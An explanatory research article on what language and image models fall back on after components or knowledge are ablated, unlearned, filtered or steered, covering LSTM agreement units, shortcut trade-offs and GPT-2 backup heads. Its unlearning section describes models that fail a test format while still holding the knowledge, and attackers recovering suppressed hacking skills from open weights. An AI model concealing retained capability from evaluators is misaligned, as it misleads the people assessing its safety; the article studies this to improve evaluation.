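# What models fall back on after a mechanism is removed or unlearned

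## What it means to remove something from a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually as the network processes a huge amount of text. Nobody enters facts or skills one at a time, so there is no separate entry to delete for each one. People still try to remove things from models. Researchers disable a component to learn what it does, and companies want to remove a private person's address, a copyrighted novel, or the steps for making a virus more infectious.

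All of these are removals, meaning deliberate attempts to disable a component, a piece of knowledge or a concept in a model. The model still has to produce a next word afterwards, and the fallback is whatever now produces that word. The fallback may work as well as what it replaced, or it may be worse in ways that are easy to miss.

### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, and the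 layers affect one another only through what they add to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head at the last word can copy over information that an earlier layer stored at "Colosseum". Each layer has several heads, which work independently and in parallel. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately.

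At the top of the stack the model normalises the sum, rescaling it by a factor that depends on its overall size, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Out comes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and "Rome" should have the highest. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the whole thing in a form that comes down to

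logits = W · LN(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

where each C is what one component added, LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix. If one treats the rescaling as fixed for a given input, the score for "Rome" splits into shares, one per component. A component's share is its direct effect. This leaves out whatever the component achieves by way of later ones, which compute their own outputs from a sum that already contains its contribution. Researchers often follow the logit margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of a particular wrong one such as "Paris", because a change that lifts every score equally leaves the output as it was.

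*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of the network that is causally responsible for a behaviour.

The additive design makes the effect of a removal hard to determine. Removing one term from the sum leaves the others, some of which may also favour "Rome". Every later component then gets a different input and may add something different. The rescaling also changes with the size of the sum, so the shares of untouched components can change too.

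### Ablation

An ablation replaces the output of a chosen component while the model runs and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For example, to test whether one attention head carries the landmark's location to the end of "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can overwrite that head's output and check whether "Rome" is still the most likely next token. Choosing the replacement output is harder than it looks.

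Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning in a model. If a head's output is never near zero in normal use, setting it to zero sends a very unusual signal to later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason why zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in those layers.

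Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts. This average still carries information the prompts have in common, such as the text being in English. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) justifies using the average on the grounds that it is the best general estimate of the true value when a later component cannot have that value. However, an average of many real outputs may not resemble any of them.

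Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, such as "The Louvre is in". That value is realistic but misleading, since it may carry information about the wrong building.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, have a useful pair of words for what is going on. Any ablation *deletes* information about the input. It may also *spoof*, which means inserting false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different prompt or ends up with contradictory signals that it never met in training. Their remedy is to search for the single constant value that does the least damage on average. A constant tells the model nothing about the particular input, so the deletion is complete. A random replacement drawn without regard to the input amounts to an average over constants, and it can never do better than the best one. Whatever extra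 damage it does must therefore come from spoofing. (Some spoofing can survive even with the best constant, since every available value may mean something to the later layers.)

This makes fallbacks harder to study. If a researcher replaces the head's output with its output from the Louvre prompt and the model then answers "Paris", it would be wrong to conclude that the model fell back on a related city, because the researcher introduced Paris with the replacement.

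### Unlearning, data filtering and steering

Unlearning means further training or editing that should make a finished model lose chosen knowledge or skills. The developer draws up a forget set, say twenty questions and answers about one private person, and a retain set of material that the model should go on handling as before. A typical method then adjusts the weights to minimise

L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

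where the first term falls as the old answers become less probable, the second rises as performance on the retain set gets worse, and λ sets the balance. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe many variants. Some train in a substitute reply, and others work on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while running) instead of its words. But the plain version has a gap that matters a great deal here. As Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, it lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying what should replace it. Probabilities have to add up to one, so something gains what the old answer loses.

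Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for a process whose result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. They would call everything else that goes by the name suppression, editing or alignment, including training a model to refuse or to give a different answer. Most people in the field use the term more loosely, which is more practical for describing what has been tried.

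Data filtering happens before the model is trained. The developer removes texts from the training data, for example every document that a filter flags as relevant to biological weapons, and trains on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) train language models from scratch this way in *Deep Ignorance*. Strictly speaking, such a model loses nothing because it never had the material, which makes filtering the cleanest of the four methods. But filtering can still leave a concept in the data, because filters work on documents and there is no clear line between the documents that convey a concept and those that don't. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of Spiderman in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of him found in the data and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything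 red and blue, or everything about spiders, would remove far more than intended.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while it runs. A direction is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream. One common way to find a direction for a subject, such as weddings, is to average the activations on texts about it and subtract the average on other texts. Subtracting a multiple of that direction at each step should make the model avoid weddings, and adding it should make the model bring them up everywhere. Researchers also take directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of directions, called SAE latents, many of which a person can interpret.

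The four methods differ in what they alter and in whether the network trains without the missing part.

| Removal | What it alters | Training without the removed part |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Activations, while the model runs | None |
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | None |
| Unlearning | Weights of a finished model | Some, as part of the removal |
| Data filtering | Training data, and through it all the weights | The whole of training |

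Training can build new routes to an answer in a network. A plain ablation involves no further training, so anything that takes over must have been in the network already. Unlearning does involve training, and its retain term rewards the network for keeping its performance up by any means, some of which may be new. The table describes the usual practice, but a researcher can also make an ablation permanent by editing the weights, or train an ablated network further. That further training can also build new routes.

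### What can come out afterwards

Suppose someone uses one of these methods to remove a model's ability to connect the Colosseum with Rome, then asks the model which city the Colosseum is in. Several things can happen.

- Another component does the same job, and the answer is still "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, a switch that stays on as long as either of its inputs does. A component that matters little in the intact model and much once another is gone is a backup component, and when later components make up for part of an ablation researchers speak of self-repair.
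- A simpler cue decides. The model may give "Rome" for any ancient amphitheatre, which is right for the Colosseum and wrong for the one in Nîmes. Cues that predict the right answer without the knowledge a test is after are shortcuts.
- A related concept takes the place of the missing one, and the model answers "Athens" in a perfectly fluent sentence.
- The model refuses, or gives a non-answer: it has no information on that, or Italy has many fine monuments.
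- The output becomes incoherent, a string of repeated or broken tokens.
- The answer starts out wrong and then recovers, as in "Athens. No, that's not right, it is in Rome." A test that reads only the first word will miss this.

People usually want a removal to leave a model that lacks the knowledge. That model still has to produce some answer, so it may guess, for example "Athens", or say that it doesn't know. A model that has the fact but no longer states it can give the same answer.

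It is also not obvious which failure is preferable. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that sometimes produces gibberish on forgotten topics. It argues that gibberish can be better than a plausible wrong answer, because the reader can see that something is missing. That seems right for a question about a drug dose, but it is less reassuring if the gibberish spreads to neighbouring topics that nobody meant to affect.

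### Why a lower score does not settle it

Most removals come with test scores from before and after, but a low score afterward doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 25% after, which is what blind guessing would give. A model that has lost the knowledge would score about 25%, but so would one that has broken down and always picks the first option. A model that has learned to fail at questions in this format might score the same and still explain the subject at length when asked in another format. Chen and colleagues make the general point that low scores on the forget set can reflect refusal, guessing or breakdown as well as real forgetting.

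A model that scores below chance on a multiple-choice test by reliably ranking the right answer last must still be able to tell which answer is right, and anyone who notices can reverse the ranking to recover it. Yoon and colleagues add that a model retrained without the forget set may still answer some of the questions correctly, because the same facts appear elsewhere in its data. A model that refused every question would beat the retrained model on the usual measures, even though the retrained model is the one unlearning tries to imitate. A high score is also weak evidence that knowledge remains, since the answer options can give away the answer to a model that knows nothing about the subject.

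A test of unlearning may also use the wrong questions. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning data without permission and later has to unlearn it. Afterwards, the model fails on every problem in that dataset, but it may still be better at mathematics in general than if it had never been trained on the data. A test that only repeats the old problems cannot detect this.

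How much this matters depends on who might try to recover the capability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material under ordinary prompting, which is enough if users can only prompt the model and don't try unusual prompts. At the middle level, the internal traces are weaker but partly recoverable. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one that never saw the data. Only this level protects against an attacker who has the weights, and achieving it in large language models remains an open problem.

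That attacker is a realistic worry with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) describes as a model of the three-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot first removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports the company's claims that the model is now worse at hacking and rivals the top American models at coding. Moonshot claims only to have reduced the hacking skill. Hacking draws heavily on programming, so a model that programs well may work out some of what the missing texts would have taught it. A lower score on a hacking test also wouldn't show whether the model never acquired the knowledge, or whether it now declines or fumbles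 tasks that it would manage after a little more training.

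## Networks that fell back on a simpler cue: verb agreement and car images

English verbs agree in number with their subjects, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". A language model could get most verbs right by simply matching each one to the last noun before it. This rule can fail when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models do worse overall on such sentences, and that their pattern of errors may point to surface-level heuristics rather than a general rule of agreement.

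Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked inside a network to find out how it chose the verb form. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of language model common before transformers that reads one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. It had 1,300 units in two layers, and other researchers had trained it on Wikipedia to predict the next word. The team gave it the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and the intact network did well even on the hard ones.

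### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues then applied zero ablation to each unit in turn. Only ablating unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on sentences where the noun between the subject and verb differed in number from the subject. Unit 776 mattered when the subject was plural, and unit 988 when it was singular.

| Start of the sentence | Unit ablated | Intact | After ablation |
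|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boys near Pat | 776 | 68.9% | 39.9% |
| The boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| The boys near the cars | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |

When the subject and verb were adjacent or separated only by a short phrase such as "most probably", neither ablation lowered accuracy by as much as ten points. The drop was larger with a longer phrase, even though it contained no noun. With "openly and deliberately" in between, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 79.2% for plural subjects and from 98.7% to 82% for singular ones.

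The reason lies in how the two units store information. At each word, an LSTM unit updates its memory like this:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new input

f and i are values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every word. To carry "plural" from "boys" to the verb, a unit has to let it in at "boys" (a high i), then keep it (f near 1) and block "car" (i near 0). Units 776 and 988 both behave this way. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject until the verb, and its connections to the two number units raise f and lower i. The network therefore has some representation of where the subject's phrase ends, and uses it to keep the stored grammatical number from being overwritten.

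The rest of the network also encodes number, but less reliably. Lakretz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. It worked for a few words, but at the second noun it began to predict the opposite number, because those units now encoded the number of "car". Ten of these short-range units in the second layer feed directly into the choice of verb form. Ablating them hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units.

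So the intact network already had both mechanisms, and in "the boys near the car" the long-range one signals a plural verb while the short-range one signals a singular verb. The long-range units nearly always encode the correct grammatical number, even when the network picks the wrong verb, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that interference from the short-range units causes those mistakes.

### Did the network follow the last noun?

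The results only partly support the idea that the network lost its grammar and fell back on the last noun. A network that simply matched the last noun would choose "greets" after "the boys near the car" and score close to 0% on such sentences, but this one scored 48.0%. It wasn't guessing at random, since it gives the same output every time it reads the same sentence. The remaining cues favoured the right verb in about half the sentences, presumably depending on the particular words. The short-range units gained influence without determining the verb on their own. They came closest to doing so in sentences with a name between the subject and the verb, where the score was 39.9%, but the intact network already struggled with those sentences.

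The last row of the table is a bigger problem for this reading. In "the boys near the cars", the last noun is plural, like the subject, so a network that relied on the last noun should have stayed near 99% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 78.3%, so something besides the last noun was biasing it towards the singular.

Lakretz and colleagues mention another possible fallback, the more frequent verb form. In English the plural form is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you", so "greet" is usually more common than "greets", and a network without a better cue would tend to choose it. They offer this to explain why the intact network does worse on singular subjects. It also fits the drop after ablating unit 988, but not the drop after ablating unit 776. If the network fell back on plural verbs, ablating 776 should have done little damage, because the plural was the right answer.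 And in "the boy near the cars", the last noun and the frequent form both favour the wrong verb. A network relying on those two cues would score near zero, but this one still got 54.2%, so some information about the singular subject must have survived.

The ablation itself may have caused some of the errors. Each long-range unit stores a clearly negative value when the subject has the number it specialises in, and seems to store a value much closer to zero otherwise. Setting unit 776, which specialises in plurals, to zero may therefore leave it in much the same state as a singular subject would. If so, the ablation removed the plural signal and also inserted a false singular one, which Li and Janson call spoofing. That would explain the errors on "the boys near the cars". Mean ablation might have helped to separate the two effects, but Lakretz and colleagues used only zero ablation.

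### Singular as the default

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) argued for a different fallback in a follow-up on Italian, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. Italian plural verbs don't double as infinitives, as English ones do, so the singular and plural forms are closer in frequency. The researchers studied 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much damage ablating each one alone did, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten.

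When the subject was plural and a singular noun came between it and the verb, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were removed, then to around 10% as more were removed. The models were then choosing the wrong verb nearly every time, as expected if a simpler cue had taken over. They could have been agreeing with the last noun or favouring the singular in general. Sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between help to distinguish the two, because favouring the singular gives the right verb and agreeing with the last noun gives the wrong one. All 20 models did better on these sentences. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the models had developed a "default bias" towards the singular and a small mechanism devoted mainly to the plural.

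This fallback seems specific to number. In the same experiment with gender, where an Italian adjective must match a masculine or feminine subject, accuracy fell to near chance after three units were removed and went no lower. A last-noun rule would have pushed it well below chance. So the models had no comparable fallback for gender, or at least none strong enough to decide the answer.

The Italian study also found that the short-range units can take over without any ablation. In a sentence like "the son that the boy observes avoids", the long-range units are already storing the number of "son" when the network has to choose the form of "observes". The short-range units can still supply the number of "boy", and the network does better than chance. If another noun separates "boy" from its verb, the short-range units fail, and the network tends to make the inner verb agree with "son", whose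 number the long-range units are storing.

Work on transformers supports the singular default. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small transformer. Removing the latents for "plural" from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. Removing the latents for "singular" had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats the absence of a mark as singular, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. This is hard to explain as a drift towards the more frequent verb form, at least for verbs like "do" and "have", whose plural form is also the infinitive and so appears more often.

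Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1b, where the neurons that process the subject's number respond strongly to plural nouns and treat singular nouns much like words that aren't nouns. Versions of the Pythia models saved very early in training, before they had learned agreement, chose the singular verb whatever the subject was. The singular default therefore existed before the mechanism, which could explain why it reappears when the mechanism is gone.

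What happens after an ablation still depends on the replacement value. Yao and colleagues isolated a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, and measured the difference in log probability between the right and wrong verb. In the intact model this averaged 3.48, which makes the right verb typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Mean ablation of the circuit cut it to 0.76, or about twice as likely. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a copy of the sentence whose subject was switched between singular and plural reversed it to −2.29, making the wrong verb about ten times as likely. Only the mean ablation is evidence about a fallback, and it left a weak preference for the right verb, perhaps partly because a second attention head carries some of the same information. But the 0.76 is an average over singular and plural subjects, so it could hide a lean towards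 the singular, which would largely cancel out.

Larger models may also spread agreement over more units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they zeroed the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for random units. In the LSTM, removing a single unit out of 1,300 had lowered accuracy by 44 points. The comparison is rough, because the 7.61-point average covers many phenomena besides agreement and the test sentences mostly lack a misleading noun. The drop also ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. When they replaced the units with an average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88 points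 for the chosen units and 5.82 for random ones. Much of the damage therefore had little to do with grammar.

### Training a network not to use the background

Networks that classify images also learn shortcuts, and researchers have developed many ways to remove them through training. They usually hope the network will then rely on the object it is supposed to recognise, but it may rely on another shortcut if the data contain one.

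*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to measure this. Each image shows a car in the middle, a background, and another object on the right. The network has to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. The background is also either urban, such as an alley or crosswalk, or country, such as a forest road or field road. The other object is either urban, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or country, such as a cow or horse.

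In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. A network can therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly without using the car itself. The test images contain every combination equally often, so Li and colleagues can measure reliance on each shortcut separately. The background gap is the accuracy the network would have on the training mix minus its accuracy on images where only the background is mismatched. They calculate an object gap in the same way, and a third gap for images where both are mismatched.

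Li and colleagues tested, among other methods, group distributionally robust optimisation (gDRO), which gives extra weight during training to whichever group of images the network performs worst on. The method needs labels to define the groups, and they ran it with labels for the background only, for the object only, and for both.

| Training | Accuracy on the training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both mismatched |
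|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| gDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| gDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| gDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels, the background gap shrank by ten points and the object gap more than doubled. Accuracy on images with only a mismatched object fell from 86.5% to 69.1%. Training against the object shrank the object gap and widened the background gap. The three other label-based methods showed the same pattern, some more strongly. SUBG, which balances the training data, brought the object gap to zero and raised the background gap to 60.2 points. Each method would have looked successful to someone who measured only the shortcut it targeted.

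Methods that infer the labels have the same problem. One of them, EIIL, uses a partly trained network to guess which images contain a shortcut, and the outcome can depend on whether that network has made one pass through the training data or two. A standard network learns the background first, and after one pass its answers match the background in 82.6% of images. After a second pass, it relies less on the background and more on the object. With a network from the first pass, EIIL reduced the background gap to 4.2 but raised the object gap to 24.7. With one from the second pass, it reduced the object gap to 6.8 but raised the background gap to 21.5.

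Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, but the evidence there is weaker. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark raised a network's accuracy on cartons by 36 points after training with altered backgrounds, compared with 30 points without that training. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the difference comes to three pictures. Watermarks lowered overall accuracy by about the same amount with or without that training.

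### Why the other gap widens

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that when a network is trained not to use the background, the object gap can widen even if the network gives the object exactly the same weight as before. A wider gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned to use the object more.

Alavi analyses a simple linear classifier that adds up evidence from the thing it should recognise (the core) and from several shortcuts. Training uses edited images in which some of the shortcuts are random, and Alavi calls those shortcuts covered. In the version of the model based on logistic regression, a covered shortcut ends up with no influence. An uncovered one that matches the label in a share ρ of the training images contributes log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), which for 95% is about 2.9. The total is

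core + matching uncovered shortcuts − mismatched uncovered shortcuts

and the classifier is right whenever this is above zero.

Suppose the car itself contributes 2 to the total. For a truck on a forest road next to a stop sign, the road adds 2.9 and the stop sign subtracts 2.9, so the total is 2 and the answer is right. When the background is covered, the stop sign still subtracts 2.9 but the road adds nothing, so the total drops to −0.9 and the answer is wrong. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. It turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when the earlier total was above zero and no larger than the missing shortcut's contribution.

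Covering the background can still be worthwhile, as the same arithmetic shows. For a truck in an alley next to a stop sign, it raises the total from nearly −4 to −0.9. The model still gets the image wrong, but a slightly stronger core would correct it. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as more shortcuts are covered, even while accuracy on particular groups does.

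UrbanCars fits this fairly well. gDRO with background labels widened the object gap but narrowed the gap for images with both object and background mismatched, from 68.5 to 56.5. If a network ignores the background, a mismatched background should do no extra harm, so the object gap should equal the gap with both mismatched. For SUBG with background labels, the two gaps are 36.4 and 35.8. Alavi's proof doesn't guarantee this agreement, because these methods reweight or resample images rather than edit them.

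Alavi also trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, then covered every possible combination of the shortcuts. When covering a shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy, the change was in the predicted direction 97.6% of the time. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average in groups where the newly covered shortcut had been helping and another, uncovered one was mismatched. Groups whose mismatched shortcuts were all covered were predicted to be unaffected, but they lost 8.5 points, mostly because the networks were poor at recognising the animals and the remaining shortcuts had been making up for this. The effect was much smaller on composite photographs of birds, where covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures with a misleading watermark.

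The LSTM and the car classifiers came to rely on simpler cues in different ways. Lakretz and colleagues changed no weights, so whatever decided the verb after the ablation was already in the network. The short-range units were a poor substitute for the long-range ones, whereas the backup heads in GPT-2 small do much the same job as the heads they replace. Li and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways, so the training itself determined how much each network relied on the object. The training may have strengthened that cue or only removed what used to offset it, and we can't tell which from the gaps alone. In Alavi's cat and dog networks, subtracting the covered shortcut's measured effect from each image's score predicted the size of the accuracy changes with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that losing the shortcut's support explains much of the effect, at least when the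 training uses edited images.

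## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer with 124 million weights and twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. In one well-studied task, three heads supply most of the answer, but ablating all three hardly changes the output.

The task is to continue sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, since John is giving the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit margin of 3.56.

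### How the circuit picks a name

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occur twice, and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads with a large direct effect on the margin, then for the heads that influence those, and so on.

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
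|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
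| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over from the name movers after an ablation |

The name movers can copy either name, and the S-inhibition heads determine which. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The heads' signal has two parts, the repeated name itself and its position. Reversing only the name cut the margin for "Mary" from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing only the position cut it to −0.99. Reversing both cut it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

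The circuit also suggests that repeating both names could cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

### Eight heads that no one was looking for

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names so that the averages contain no information about which name is repeated. The margin fell by only 5%.

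Other heads now had large direct effects on the answer. Wang and colleagues chose eight of them as backup name movers, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. A head qualified if its effect passed a 2% threshold and it didn't already belong to another group. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

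The standard check on a circuit, which ablates everything outside it and tests whether the rest can still do the task, would have missed these heads. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's margin, while a smaller circuit with no backups or negative name movers came within 0.1. But when parts of the circuit are ablated as well, the full model holds up much better than the smaller circuit. Even the larger circuit is incomplete by this second test. A search found combinations of heads whose removal left the margins of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original margin.

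Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads exist because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so makes it less likely to rely on any one part. This is plausible, but dropout can't fully explain self-repair, since one form of self-repair also occurs in models trained without it.

### Copy suppression

That form involves the negative name movers, which are heads that push against the right answer. It seems odd for a trained model to contain such heads, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of them does on ordinary text. It is head 10.7, meaning head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero.

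In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict words that have already appeared, so "love" gets a high score. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers have raised the score of "Mary", which also appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers it. "Mary" is the right answer in this case, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's answer.

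Much of this can be seen in the weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated that, for 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head would attend most to an earlier copy of that token. They also calculated that, for 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores fall the most. In a third test, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions on web text moved, compared with ablating the head's direct effect entirely. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect for many other heads, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that copy suppression explains nearly all of what the head does.

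Copy suppression leads to self-repair almost automatically. If the name movers no longer raise the score of "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress and lowers that score less. No other head has to take over the name movers' role. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

The backup heads attend to "Mary" less when the name movers copy it. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves. It isn't clear what triggers this change. McDougall and colleagues found that most backups responded in much the same way without the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", so the signal must lie in another part of that output.

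### The hand-off in numbers

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal with more detailed measurements, using zero ablation and 96 sentences from a single template. Ablating the three name movers lowered the intact model's margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. The earlier drop was 5%, and the different sentences and replacement values may explain the difference.

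They also compared ablating heads together with ablating them one at a time.

| Ablated heads | Separate drops in margin, added up | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the summed damage of ablating them separately. Random sets of eleven heads show no such excess. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would conclude that each name mover contributes about 0.1 and that the backups matter even less.

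The direct effects on the margin give a very different picture of the same heads:

| Heads | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |
| All heads | +2.313 | +2.072 | −0.241 |

The name movers supply slightly more than all the heads put together, because the other 133 are working against the answer on balance. When the name movers go, the remaining heads make up 2.278 of the missing 2.519, or about 90%. (The totals fall a little short of the actual margins, 2.574 and 2.290, because other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers, also contribute.)

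The backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.567. Head 10.6, a typical case, attends to "Mary" even before the name movers are removed, but its contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 afterward. The change is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues ablated one, two and then three name movers, the average size of the backups' output grew by 3%, 8% and 15%, while that of random heads changed by no more than 1%.

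### What the other 133 heads are doing

Just over half of the repair, 1.165 out of 2.278, comes from heads that aren't on the backup list. Most of this is probably because the negative name movers oppose the answer less. Wang and colleagues had already noticed this in both heads after the ablation, and saw that head 10.7 even began to support the answer. Copy suppression might explain that as well, because if the weakened model partly predicts "John", the head will lower the score of "John", which widens the margin.

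McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed when they ablated the name movers, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. The same share of the figures above would be about 0.89, or roughly three quarters of what the 133 heads gained, though this is a rough estimate because the two experiments differed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, also single out head 10.7. When they varied the signal from two of the name movers by degrees, this head reacted seven times as strongly as any other they tested, which fits their view that an ablation releases existing compensation rather than recruiting it.

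Some of the rest may come from the final rescaling, which can magnify the remaining contributions when a large one is gone. This is the only possible explanation for heads in layers 0 to 8, because they run before any of the name movers and their output can't depend on whether the name movers are there. Wang and colleagues list S-inhibition heads, which are all in layers 7 and 8, among the heads that support the right answer after the ablation. Their output must be the same as it was before the ablation.

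The same reasoning applies to two of the eight official backups, 9.0 and 9.7. Two of the three name movers are also in layer 9, where all the heads run in parallel, and the third is in layer 10, so ablating them can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. These two heads were listed as backups because their effect was large enough after the ablation, and the criterion didn't require that effect to have grown.

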